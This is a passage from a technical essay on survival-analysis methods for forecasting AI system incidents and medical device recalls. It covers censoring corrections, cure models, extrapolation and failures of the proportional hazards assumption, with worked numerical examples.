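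| Method | 20% censored, proportional hazards | 20% censored, not proportional | 60% censored, proportional hazards | 60% censored, not proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model, straight-line effects | 2.98 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 5.93 |
| DeepSurv | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Doubly robust network | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Buckley–James network | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Random survival forest | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
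| Bayesian trees | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The flexibility of the model matters far more than the loss. The flexible methods all had similar errors, while the Cox model's error was roughly ten times larger even when hazards were proportional. Buckley–James had a lower error than DeepSurv in 15 of the 16 settings that Hu and colleagues tabulated for this sample size, usually by a small margin. The Bayesian trees were best or tied for best in all 16. They model the logarithm of the event time and treat each censored time as an unknown value beyond the end of follow-up, which is a way of fitting a censored likelihood.

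Ausset and colleagues report much larger margins in favour of weighting. With 200 simulated training cases, half of them censored, weighted linear regression had a mean squared error of 1.49, against 2.94 for a random survival forest and 7.61 for a Cox model. They argue that minimising an estimate of squared error directly leads to lower squared error than estimating a distribution and then taking its mean.

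The argument is reasonable, but it can hardly explain this gap. The researchers simulated the data from a Cox model, so the Cox regression had the right form and should not have been five times worse. Its large error may come from how the software converted its output into a predicted time. The weighted regression's error also fell from 1.81 to 1.24 as the censored share rose from 25% to 75%, which is hard to explain because censoring removes information. On the cancer data described earlier, the Cox model's typical error was 18.8 years, against 3.2 for weighted linear regression, although the Cox model ranked patients slightly better. That test covered only patients with recorded deaths, so it excluded those who outlived their follow-up.

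In Ausset and colleagues' simulations, weighting helped most at moderate levels of censoring. When 90% of 1,000 cases were censored, too few observed events remained to estimate the weights reliably.

### When the calendar sets the follow-up

Statisticians call censoring administrative when follow-up ends for every system on the same date. A model's generation nearly determines when systems built on it were deployed, so an analyst who uses generation as a feature can almost work out how long each system's follow-up lasts.

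Weighting then fails. Suppose that, of the same 200 systems, the 100 with two years of follow-up use an older generation and the 100 with one year use a newer one. For the newer generation, G is 1 up to one year and 0 afterwards. The only newer systems with a known two-year value are the nine or ten that have already had an incident, each with a weight of 1. Their average incident time, 0.49 years, becomes the newer generation's forecast of incident-free time over two years. The older generation's forecast is 1.81 years, which is the true value for both.

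Weighting cannot fix this, because it uses observed systems to represent similar unobserved ones, and no newer system has been observed for two years. An analyst can leave generation out of the model for G, as in the earlier calculation, and let older systems represent newer ones. This works only if the two generations are equally risky, which is often what the analyst wants to find out. The doubly robust loss also divides by G, so it doesn't solve the problem either. Buckley–James still gives an answer, but the survival model must predict the newer generation's risk in its second year without any data from that year.

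*The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) finds the same fault in the commonly used Brier score with inverse probability of censoring weights (IPCW). It shows that if the features reveal exactly how long each case is followed, the forecast with the best expected score matches the true survival curve until follow-up ends and then drops to zero. For the newer generation, that means forecasting that every system will have an incident by the end of the second year.

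A binary classifier learns this false forecast if the analyst trains it to predict whether an event has happened by t and leaves out the cases censored before t. Kvamme and Borgan trained one on 10,000 simulated cases with a constant hazard. When one feature revealed the length of follow-up, the classifier's curves were close to the truth until the end of follow-up and then fell to zero, as predicted. Yet the classifier got a better weighted Brier score than the true survival function.

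Two more realistic simulations compared the classifier with a network trained on the censored likelihood. When follow-up depended on the features in a complicated way, the classifier could not use that dependence, and the likelihood network had the better score under every weighting except one that used the true follow-up times. When the dependence was simple, the classifier had the better weighted scores, although it was less accurate on complete data.

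The problem also appeared in the records of KKBox, a music streaming service. The event was a customer's cancellation, and follow-up ended for everyone on 29 January 2017. With the usual weights, the classifier scored better than the likelihood network at long horizons. Kvamme and Borgan also scored each horizon using only customers who could have been followed that long, which keeps the Brier score proper, and the likelihood network then scored better.

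They expect the problem mainly with neural networks and similar methods, since simpler models seldom predict follow-up precisely. AI systems may be an exception, because even a table of averages can produce the error when the system's generation is a feature.

Removing the generation label may not help, because other features can reveal the date. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, describe this problem in medical images, where changes in equipment and procedures show roughly when a scan was made. A model can then learn how much follow-up a patient had instead of the patient's risk. The size of an AI system's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, would probably indicate the date just as well. And if newer generations are safer or more dangerous, removing every trace of generation makes follow-up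 depend on risk in a way the remaining features don't explain, which violates independent censoring.

As checks, Xu and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the deployment date from the features, and counting the systems deployed too recently for the chosen horizon. They also suggest using the deployment date alone as a risk score. If later deployment appears to predict incidents, either the cut-off is distorting the measure or the risk has changed over time. Finally, they compare pairs of systems with the same outcome and similar recorded times to see whether the model consistently gives the system deployed later a higher risk.

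Their main remedy is to use only cases with at least n years of potential follow-up when forecasting n years ahead. This removes the distortion, as they show on a set of mammograms, but it excludes many cases in a growing field. For a two-year forecast made in September 2026, it would exclude roughly 44% of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list, including all the newest. The alternative is to forecast over a shorter horizon. Both generations in the example have a full first year on record, and plain squared error correctly gives each a restricted mean of 0.95 years over that year.

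### The censored likelihood on the same data

The censored likelihood doesn't divide by G, so it still works when generation is a feature. As shown earlier, if the newer generation's hazard is a constant 0.1 per year, one year of follow-up is enough to recover it. The restricted mean over two years is then correctly estimated as 1.81, or as 1.90 if the hazard is 0.05 instead.

The second year of that forecast depends on the assumption of a constant hazard. If the analyst instead fits a separate hazard for each generation and year, the newer generation's second-year hazard does not appear in the loss, so every value fits equally well and the records cannot determine the forecast. Weighted squared error and the classifier still produce a definite forecast, but it is wrong because, among the newer systems, they are fitted only to those that have already failed.

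The likelihood has its own bias when operators record incidents and incident-free time differently. Xu and colleagues point out that an event can enter the records on any date, while a case without one counts as event-free only up to its last documented check. Suppose that check was six months before the records closed, and the true hazard is 0.1 per year. The likelihood then estimates a hazard of about 0.13 per year for systems deployed two years ago and 0.19 for those deployed one year ago, so the newer ones again look more dangerous. The bias disappears if follow-up for every system ends on the same date as the search for incidents, provided that the records would include any incident up to that date.

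## What a short follow-up cannot reveal

Correcting for censoring recovers the survival curve only over the observed follow-up period. Forecasts that agree up to the end of follow-up have the same loss however much they differ afterwards. Jonkers and colleagues prove that when follow-up varies between systems, a strictly proper loss determines S(t) only at times that follow-up has some chance of exceeding.

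### Three curves through the same recall figures

Lee and colleagues estimate the share of devices still free of recall only up to five years. The recall hazard is about 3.5% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the last two. An analyst must extend the curve beyond five years to estimate when a typical device will be recalled.

The simplest extension is a curve with a constant hazard that matches the five-year figure. The hazard is −log(0.918)/5, or 0.0171 per year, and the median is log 2 divided by this, about 40 years. The Weibull curve with the shape of 0.56 found earlier matches both the one-year and five-year figures, and its median is about 206 years. A third curve also matches both figures if 9.1% of devices have a constant hazard of 0.47 per year and the rest will never have a recall.

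| Curve | Recall-free at 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' estimate | 96.6% | 93.5% | 91.8% | – | – | – |
| Constant hazard | 98.3% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 84.3% | 41 | 58 |
| Weibull | 96.6% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 88.1% | 206 | 650 |
| Most never recalled | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 91.0% | none | infinite |

The three-year figure is evidence against the constant hazard, which also predicts only half the recalls estimated for the first year. But the figure cannot distinguish between the other two curves. Their predictions differ from it by 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points in opposite directions, and with only 60 recalled devices its standard error must be roughly 0.9 points. Their long-run predictions are much further apart, with half of all devices recalled within about two centuries under one curve and 90% never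 recalled under the other.

No device will stay on the market for 206 years, so a median of that length reflects the formula more than the devices. The curves already differ at ten years, when the share recalled is 16%, 12% or 9%. They hardly differ over the first five years, when the average recall-free time is 4.79, 4.73 and 4.72 years.

### Why no score can test a predicted mean

A score elicits a summary of a distribution, such as its mean or median, if forecasting the true value of that summary gives the lowest expected score. With complete data, squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median. Taggart and colleagues study data in which every case has the same fixed horizon and the analyst sees only the smaller of the event time and the horizon. They prove that a score can still elicit quantiles from such data, but not the mean.

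The proof uses two distributions that agree up to the horizon. Suppose the horizon is two years and 90% of systems have their first incident at six months. The other 10% have theirs at three years in one case and at thirteen years in the other. The mean incident time is 0.75 years in the first case and 1.75 in the second, but the two-year records are the same in both because the last 10% of systems are still incident-free at two years. Any score computed from these records therefore has the same expected value for a given forecast in both cases. The forecast with the best expected score is also the same, so it cannot equal the mean in both cases.

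Both means in this example are shorter than the horizon, but they are still hard to check because a mean depends on exactly when the late incidents happen, even if there are few of them. The median is six months in both cases because it depends only on when half the systems have had an incident.

To score a forecast x of the α-quantile, the time by which a share α of systems have had an incident, the analyst cuts off both x and the event time t at the horizon. The loss is then

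α(t − x) if x is less than t, and (1 − α)(x − t) otherwise.

For the ten systems and α = 0.25, the total loss is lowest, at 2.0, for a forecast of 1.5 years. It is 2.25 for a forecast of one year and for any forecast of two years or more. For the median, all forecasts of two years or more tie for the lowest loss, so the analyst can conclude only that the median is later than two years. Among the medical devices, the 5% quantile is between one and three years, but the median cannot be determined.

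The theorem is a serious problem for squared error because squared error targets the mean. No other way of scoring a single predicted mean against the same records would remove the bias described earlier. The corrections for censoring avoid the theorem only by using longer follow-up for some systems or a survival model, or by changing the target to the restricted mean.

Taggart and colleagues consider only a fixed horizon, but the two-distribution argument also works when follow-up varies between systems, provided that follow-up has a maximum length and censoring is independent. Two distributions that agree up to that maximum then produce the same records.

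The problem arises at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where the three researchers work. They examined two flood-forecasting systems that run a set of simulations seven days ahead. For one system, more than 87% of cases included at least one simulation in which the river stayed below the minor flood level for all seven days, so they could not calculate a mean time to flood from the set.

The researchers also used quantile losses to turn single-time forecasts of strong wind reaching a Sydney bay into intervals meant to contain half the outcomes. Training on 2023 data cut the average interval score for 2024 from 6.02 to 2.66 hours (lower is better). Some of that gain came from replacing a single time with an interval. Strong wind arrived in 73% of the training cases, and the researchers warn that rarer events would need more data.

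### Systems that may never have an incident

Some AI systems may never cause an incident, however long they run. Medical statisticians use cure models for the equivalent case, patients who will never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the usual form:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p Sᵤ(t),

where p is the share of cases that will eventually have the event and Sᵤ(t) is the survival function for that share alone. The third curve through the recall figures is a model of this kind, with p = 0.091.

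The survival curve levels off at 1 − p, the share of systems that never have an incident, instead of falling to zero. The area under it is therefore infinite, and so is the mean. Squared error targets the mean, so it has no finite value to estimate, even with unlimited follow-up. The median is also infinite if more than half the systems never have an incident. The probability of an incident within five years is still well defined, and the censored likelihood works for this model as for any other.

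Estimating p is the hard part because the data must extend past the time by which every system that can have an incident has had one. Until then, a system without an incident may have one later or never, and its record is the same in both cases. The analyst cannot find that time by scoring forecasts of it either. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no scoring function elicits the largest possible value of a quantity, even with complete data.

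They also show that a proper score for whole distributions may barely penalise a badly wrong tail. For example, if a forecast gives 99.9% weight to the true distribution and 0.1% to one with an infinite mean, the forecast's mean is infinite, but its expected loss under the log score is at most 0.001 higher per system than that of the true distribution.

Analysts often look for a plateau, a long stretch at the end of the survival curve with no events. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show one in a leukaemia trial with about seven years of follow-up, with no events for more than a year before the end. When they cut the same data off at one year, the plateau was gone. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging a plateau by eye can lead analysts to overestimate the share of subjects who will never have the event.

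Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a rule, proposed by Selukar and Othus, that replaces this judgment with a number. The analyst fits a cure model and divides Sᵤ by S at the end of follow-up. A ratio below 0.05 suggests that few late events remain. For the recall figures, the ratio at five years is 0.095/0.918, or 0.10, so five years is too short to conclude that 91% of devices will never be recalled. If the model were right, the ratio would reach 0.05 after about six and a half years, but that calculation relies on the same curve that is in doubt. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that the rule is not a formal hypothesis test and does not estimate how much follow-up is needed.

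Fitting a cure model too early can make its estimates unreliable. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study by Othus and colleagues that fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two dates each. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

A plateau may also be temporary. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) uses a model in which some machines have defects that can make them fail early, and all machines can wear out, with a hazard that rises over time. Between the early failures and the wear-out, the survival curve can look flat. An AI system's risk could rise in the same way if its operating conditions drift away from its training data.

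Software engineers apply the same mathematics to a single program. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) models a program as either free of faults, so that it never fails, or failing at some rate. The probability that the program is fault-free replaces the share 1 − p and expresses the assessor's confidence in that one program. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calculates the most pessimistic prediction consistent with an assessor's beliefs. As the period ahead grows, the predicted chance of no failure shrinks towards the lowest probability of fault-freeness that those beliefs allow. If the program has already failed, that chance shrinks to zero instead.

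Little AI software is likely to be fault-free in this sense. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that the software in autonomous vehicles cannot be fault-free, because it performs a complex task with imperfect machine learning. The argument is weaker for a narrow system whose errors a person can easily catch, because a fault causes an incident only if it leads to harm. An analyst would therefore need evidence about the kind of system before assuming that many systems of that kind will never cause an incident.

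### What the likelihood estimates when its model is wrong

The censored likelihood also has a weakness, because it recovers the true curve within the follow-up period only if the assumed family of distributions contains that curve. *On inference in parametric survival data models* (Hjort, 1991) shows that when the family does not contain it, the fitted parameter approaches a "least false" value as the data grow. This value brings the assumed hazard as close as possible to the true one, weighting each time t in proportion to y(t), the share of all systems still incident-free and under observation then. Since y(t) equals S(t)G(t), the fitted curve depends on the follow-up distribution G, even though G dropped out of the likelihood.

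For a constant-hazard model, the least false value is a weighted average of the true hazard h(t):

λ = ∫ y(t) h(t) dt / ∫ y(t) dt.

The recall figures show how much this matters. The table assumes that the hazard is constant within each of the three periods and that every device has the same follow-up. It compares the results of fitting one constant hazard to the whole record with the average time of the observed recalls.

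| Follow-up (years) | Fitted hazard per year | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Average time of observed recalls (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 20 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 31 | 44 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 40 | 58 | 1.8 |

For the same devices, the fitted median doubles as follow-up grows from one year to five. The one-year fit also predicts that 16% of devices will be recalled within five years, about twice the estimated 8.2%. If the number of devices had doubled every year, the five-year fit would give a hazard of 2.5% instead of 1.7%, because most devices would have short follow-up.

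A misspecified likelihood can therefore make newer systems look more dangerous than older ones. The censored likelihood avoided this error when the hazard really was constant. If two generations both followed this recall curve, but the older had five years of follow-up and the newer had one, a constant-hazard model would give the newer generation twice the hazard. Squared error on the observed recalls would produce a larger error, with forecasts of 1.8 years for the older generation and 0.5 years for the newer.

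Hjort argues that simple models can still be worth using, because a least false parameter can be a useful summary and a moderately wrong model can give more precise estimates than a flexible one. He also derives a standard error that remains valid when the model is wrong. For the ten systems it is 0.101 per year, almost the same as the usual standard error of 0.102. But it measures uncertainty about the least false value for the existing follow-up, and that value may change when follow-up gets longer.

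### Flexible hazards and shorter forecasts

A more flexible model answers Hjort's objection within the follow-up period, but it has more parameters and so needs more incidents to estimate them. A model with a separate hazard for each period reproduces all three recall figures, and with enough data its estimates no longer depend on how follow-up is distributed, provided that the periods are short enough. Splines can do the same with a smooth curve instead of sudden jumps.

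Censored likelihood does not help beyond the follow-up period. *survextrap* (2023), which describes a software package for extending survival curves, extrapolates five years of trial data to twenty years with two spline models that describe the trial data in the same way. One lets the hazard change by any amount in either direction after the trial, which makes its forecast very uncertain. The other holds the hazard constant after the last observed event, and its forecast is much less uncertain. The difference in uncertainty comes entirely from what each model assumes about the later hazard.

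Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, tested such forecasts against what happened later. They cut off the records of 1,853 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at successive dates and fitted standard distributions and splines to the shortened records. In one group with at most three years of follow-up, 25 deaths and 77% of patients censored, estimates of mean survival over 35 years ranged from 5 to 22.5 years, depending on the model. Errors were small once there were eight years of follow-up, although that comparison included the years already observed. For the extrapolated part alone, splines had a narrower range of errors than standard distributions, but some large errors remained even when only 30–40% of patients were censored.

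Checking how well each model fit the data helped little because the fitted curves often overlapped. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, seven distributions were fitted to the same breast cancer data, and their estimates of average survival over 30 years ranged from 7.5 to 14.3 years. Adding a cure fraction and death rates from the general population narrowed the range to 13.5 to 17.5 years. The new range lies almost entirely above the old one, so the models agree more closely mainly because they share an assumption. Forecasters of AI incidents have no equivalent of national death rates to constrain their estimates for later years.

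In *The "hazards" of extrapolating survival curves*, Davies, Briggs and colleagues (2013) revisited a comparison of two hip implants after the follow-up had grown from 8 to 16 years. The original forecasts, extrapolated from the first 8 years, were very good for one implant and much poorer for the other. When the researchers first made these forecasts, they had no later data to test them against.

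A forecaster can avoid the problem by forecasting only as far as the data extend, which is five years for the medical devices. That is enough for an insurer writing annual policies, but not for a hospital that expects to use a device for ten years.

For the longer period, the forecaster can give a range and state the assumption behind it. With no assumption about the hazard after year five, the share of devices recalled within ten years could be anything from 8.2% to 100%. If the hazard after year five never rises above its average over years four and five, the share is at most 12.3%. A hospital that expects older software to become riskier can reject that limit and calculate its own.

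## The proportional hazards assumption and how it fails

The recall curves above describe all devices together. To forecast for one system, an analyst must also model how its hazard differs from that of other systems. Cox's model and many others multiply a baseline hazard h₀(t) by exp(s(x)), where the risk score s(x) does not depend on the system's age. This proportional hazards assumption lets the hazard change with age in any way, provided that the ratio between any two systems' hazards is the same at every age. If one system has three times another's hazard in its first week, it must still have three times the hazard in its fifth year. Dickman (2024), in *On the proportional hazards assumption in Cox regression*, states the assumption equivalently as a constant difference between the logarithms of the two hazards.

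The assumption also restricts the survival curves. Chen shows that each one must be a power of the baseline curve:

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(s(x)).

With a ratio of 3, for example, when baseline survival falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the other curve falls from 0.73 to 0.51. Two such curves cannot cross, so the kind of system with fewer incidents after a month must also have fewer after ten years. Chen adds that real data often violate the assumption, and that this is why more flexible models often predict better.

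The censored likelihood works with or without this assumption. The loss for a system with an incident at t is H(t | x) − log h(t | x), whatever form the hazard takes. Under proportional hazards it becomes

exp(s(x)) H₀(t) − s(x) − log h₀(t),

which is the same loss with a restricted hazard. A network that outputs a Weibull scale for each system but uses one shape for all of them has proportional hazards. If it outputs a shape for each system as well, it doesn't, and the loss is unchanged. Cox's partial likelihood, in its usual form, does build the assumption in.

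### How deployed AI systems can break it

The assumption allows a hazard to change with age, but it fails when a change affects two kinds of system to different degrees or at different ages. This could happen to AI systems in at least four ways. Only the last is supported by any data, and the figures below are invented to show the effect on the hazard ratio.

A patch changes the hazard ratio if only some systems receive it. Suppose one kind of system has a hazard of 0.3 per year and another 0.1, and after six months a patch halves the first hazard. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. If the patch had halved both hazards at the same age, the ratio would still be 3.

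Growing use can change the ratio of two systems' daily hazards even if neither system's behaviour changes, because the hazard per day is the risk per use times the number of uses per day. Suppose two chatbots have the same risk per conversation and the same traffic at launch. If traffic doubles every six months for one and stays level for the other, the ratio of their daily hazards is 1 at launch, 4 after a year and 16 after two. The ratio of their hazards per conversation stays at 1.

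A newly published attack method reaches every system on the same date but at different ages. Suppose developers deploy one generation at the start of 2024 and the next at the start of 2025. Every system has a hazard of 0.1 per year until the start of 2026, when someone publishes an attack that triples it. The two generations have the same hazard in their first year after deployment. In their second year, only the newer generation faces the attack, so its hazard is three times the older one's. In their third year, both face it and the ratio returns to 1. The two generations are equally dangerous on any given date, but a model that compares them by age would make the newer one look worse.

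Finally, engineers find and fix early faults. If a rushed system's hazard starts at 0.5 per year and drops to 0.1 once those faults are fixed, while a well-tested system's hazard stays at 0.1, the hazard ratio falls from 5 to 1. The pooled recall hazard of medical devices falls with age, and Gurov (2026), in *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, reports that a line of code becomes steadily less likely to be deleted as it ages. This evidence is indirect because neither result compares the hazards of two kinds of AI system.

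Gurov's work also shows how easily an analyst can find a changing hazard ratio where there may be none. He mined 32.5 million lines from 120 code repositories and modelled the deletion of 350,000 of them. Lines that run only under some condition had 0.98 times the deletion hazard of other lines in their first 90 days, and 1.23 times afterwards. But lines in the same repository tend to survive or be deleted together, and once he allowed for that, the effect was no longer statistically significant. He has since replaced the study with *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), which measures ten such pitfalls. AI systems built on the same model share weaknesses, so their incidents can be correlated too, and twenty of them may carry no more information than a handful of independent ones.

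### Differences that nobody measured

The observed hazard ratio can change over time even when every individual system's hazard stays constant. Suppose each system's hazard has its own multiplier Z, called a frailty, which reflects factors missing from the records, such as how well staff supervise the system. Let Z follow a gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance v. A system's hazard is Z h(t) in the safer group and r Z h(t) in the riskier group, so the ratio between two systems with the same Z, one from each group, is always r.

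The analyst can observe only group averages. Averaging exp(−ZH) over the gamma distribution gives the survival function of the safer group,

S(t) = (1 + vH)^(−1/v),

and minus the slope of its logarithm is the observed hazard, h/(1 + vH). *Individual frailty excess hazard models in cancer epidemiology* uses the same two formulas. In the riskier group, rh replaces h and rH replaces H, so its observed hazard is rh/(1 + rvH). Dividing one by the other gives

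observed ratio = r(1 + vH) / (1 + rvH).

For r = 3 and v = 1, the ratio starts at 3, falls to 1.5 when H = 1, and approaches 1 as H grows. The term 1/(1 + vH) is the average multiplier among the systems still incident-free. At H = 1, this average is one half in the safer group and one quarter in the riskier group, because more of the riskier group's most dangerous systems have already had incidents.

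By then half of the safer group and three quarters of the riskier group have had an incident. The effect is usually small when incidents are rare, and at H = 0.05 the ratio is still 2.7. But the effect can be large if a few systems carry most of the risk. A variance of about 23, with constant individual hazards averaging about 5% a year, reproduces all three of Lee and colleagues' recall-free percentages. If the safer group had that much variation, a true ratio of 3 would look like 1.4 after one year and 1.1 after five.

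Brathovde, Putter and colleagues (2024), in *The causal interpretation of acceleration factors*, measured the effect on Cox's model in simulations without censoring. When the true ratio was 3, the average estimate fell from 2.10 at a variance of 0.5 to 1.73 at a variance of 1 and 1.44 at a variance of 2. Longer follow-up moved the estimates further from the true ratio, and heavier censoring moved them closer to it, because the selection among survivors builds up over time.

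The observed ratio can also move away from 1. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which a treatment halves the hazard for half the patients and does nothing for the rest, who are at higher risk. Across all patients, the hazard ratio starts at 0.83 and falls to 0.78 by the fifth year, so the treatment seems to grow more effective even though its effect on each type of patient is constant.

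Hidden differences may even make hazards appear to cross. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* traces this argument to a 2010 commentary by Hernán. Crossing is possible under some distributions of the hidden differences, but not under the gamma formula, where a ratio that starts above 1 stays above 1. Suppose half of the safer group has a hazard of 0.1 per year and half has 2, and the riskier group's hazards are three times as high, at 0.3 and 6. After one year the observed ratio has dropped from 3 to 0.92, because almost all of the riskier group's highest-hazard systems have already had their incident.

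Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, explain that with at most one event per case, the data cannot distinguish hidden differences between cases from a real change in the hazard ratio. A forecaster can often ignore the distinction, because both explanations give the same survival curve for each group. But it matters to an operator who wants to know whether a risky kind of system becomes safer with age. Recording later incidents as well as the first would help separate the two explanations, since systems with a high multiplier tend to have several incidents. In Balan and Putter's simulations, a changing ratio was less often mistaken for hidden differences when each case had more events.

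### One ratio for hazards that cross

Suppose kind B has a constant hazard of 0.1 per year, and kind A has three times that hazard for the first six months and half of it afterwards. Cox's model still gives a single hazard ratio. The table shows the value this ratio approaches in large samples, with equal numbers of each kind and every system followed for the same length of time.

| Follow-up (years) | Cox's ratio, A to B | Share of A with an incident | Share of B with an incident |
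|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 14% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.79 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 24% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 31% | 39% |

For the same two systems, an analyst with six months of records would conclude that A is three times as dangerous as B, while one with five years of records would conclude that A is 20% less dangerous.

*Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (2026) explains that Cox's estimate is a ratio of weighted average hazards. The weights depend on how many systems of each kind are still under observation at each age. When incidents are rare and follow-up is equal, all ages up to the end of follow-up count about equally, so the estimate is close to the ratio of the cumulative hazards. After two years, that ratio is (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5)/2, or 1.125.

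Unequal follow-up changes the weights. If deployments have long doubled every year, most of the data come from young systems. With rare incidents, Cox's ratio is then about 1.2, even when the oldest records go back many years, and it is 1.75 if deployments have doubled every six months. *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (Meng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where two studies can produce different hazard ratios for a treatment that has the same effects in both, only because they recruited patients at different rates.

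How much this harms a forecast depends on the horizon. Cox's model, fitted to two years of data, predicts that 10% of A and 9% of B will have an incident within six months, but the true figures are 14% and 5%. For two years it predicts 21% and 18%, close to the true 20% and 18%. A single ratio can therefore be accurate enough for an insurer whose policies last as long as the follow-up, but it would mislead an operator deciding how closely to watch a new system in its first months.

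### Testing the assumption with few incidents

The usual test uses Schoenfeld residuals. *Testing the proportional hazards assumption in case-cohort analysis* defines the residual for an event as the value of a feature for the case that had the event, minus the feature's mean over all cases at risk at that time, weighted by their estimated hazards. If the hazard ratio is constant, the residuals show no trend with age. If a feature raises the hazard less as systems age, its residuals tend to start positive and end negative.

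In the ten-system example, broad tasks are coded as 1 and narrow tasks as 0, and the fitted hazard ratio is 4.2. At the first incident, four broad-task and six narrow-task systems were at risk, so the weighted mean of the codes is 4 × 4.2/(4 × 4.2 + 6), or 0.74. A broad-task system had the incident, so the residual is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. The residuals at the second and third incidents are 0.32 and −0.58. The Grambsch–Therneau test, which *Combined test versus logrank/Cox test in 50 randomised trials* describes as correlating rescaled residuals with event times, gives a p-value of about 0.20, so the downward trend could easily be chance.

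*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns that a large p-value from a test of proportional hazards does not verify the assumption, particularly in small datasets. Suppose an analyst has 43 incidents, the number of recalls in Ren and colleagues' data, from two groups of equal size, and the hazard ratio between the groups drops from 3 to 1.5 halfway through the incidents. Comparing the hazard ratios in the two halves at the usual 5% level would detect the drop only about 18% of the time. The analyst would need roughly 310 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting it.

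It is also easier to detect that the hazard ratio changes than to determine how it changes. *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model* reports that in a trial just large enough to find a treatment effect, the residual test could show that the ratio was rising but not whether it rose gradually or in one step. A forecaster needs to know which, because a gradual rise may continue after the records end.

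Tests of the assumption can also give false alarms. In *Implementation Matters*, Metzger (2023) simulated 3,600 scenarios with two features, only one of which violated the assumption. When the features were correlated, the version of the test in recent releases of R's survival package often flagged both, in some scenarios every time. An older approximation kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% but missed more real violations, and Metzger had found in earlier work that it also gives many false alarms if the model has the wrong form. Features of AI systems, such as developer, model generation and breadth of task, are likely to be correlated. Metzger's simulations had at most 50% of cases censored, so they offer little guidance for data with 95% censored.

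Dumas and Stensrud argue that the proportional hazards assumption rarely holds. If they are right, a test of it mainly shows whether there are enough incidents to detect a violation, and an analyst with few incidents should use knowledge of the systems to judge whether a constant hazard ratio is plausible.

### Does the failure favour squared error?

Steingrimsson and Morrison argue for squared error corrected for censoring partly because it does not require proportional hazards. If the hazards of different kinds of AI systems cross, a network trained on Cox's loss cannot represent the crossing, however much data it has, but one trained on corrected squared error can still learn the right restricted mean for each kind.

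In the crossing example, the restricted means over two years are 1.71 years for A and 1.81 for B, while over five years they differ by less than a day. The restricted mean depends on the horizon, but the analyst chooses the horizon and can state it, whereas Cox's ratio depends on the follow-up in the records. Meng and colleagues favour a related summary, the average hazard, which is the probability of an event by the horizon divided by the restricted mean. For the ten systems over two years, the average hazard equals the constant hazard that the censored likelihood gave.

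This is a good argument against Cox's model, but not against the censored likelihood. Suppose an operator follows 1,000 systems of each kind in the crossing example for two years, and an analyst fits a separate constant hazard for each kind before and after six months. On average, A has 139 first incidents in 464 system-years before six months and 62 in 1,244 after, while B has 49 in 488 and 132 in 1,325. The likelihood estimates are 0.30 and 0.05 for A, and 0.10 in both periods for B. The estimated ratio of A's hazard to B's is therefore 3 before six months and 0.5 after, and both are correct.

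This is a simple model with time-varying effects. Chen describes a neural version, Cox-Time, whose risk score depends on the system's age as well as its features, though its training procedure has only a heuristic justification. Features can also change over time. An analyst can deal with three of the four mechanisms above by recording when each system received a patch, when an attack became public and how much traffic each system had each month. But a forecast then requires predictions of future patches, attacks and traffic.

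Stratification gives each group, such as each model generation, its own baseline hazard, so the baselines can cross. It assumes a constant hazard ratio only for the remaining features. However, the model no longer gives a single ratio between generations, and *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model* notes that stratified models usually have wider confidence intervals. With 43 incidents spread over five generations, each baseline would depend on fewer than nine incidents on average.

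An accelerated failure time model assumes that a feature stretches or compresses time, so that S₁(t) = S₀(θt). If θ is 2, a system with the feature reaches any given probability of an incident in half the time. The log-normal version of Tobin's model is of this type, and can be fitted directly with the censored likelihood. Brathovde and colleagues prove that hidden differences in baseline risk leave θ unchanged. In their simulations, θ also stayed the same under every length of follow-up and degree of censoring, while Cox's ratio drifted. But survival curves can't cross if θ is constant, so this model would also fail on kinds A and B. If the feature affects some systems more than others, θ changes with time.

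Discrete-time hazard models are the most flexible of these options. A network that outputs a separate hazard for each interval lets the hazard ratio between two systems change freely from one interval to the next. A simpler model that uses the same coefficient for a feature in every interval brings back a similar restriction, usually on the odds ratio instead of the hazard ratio.

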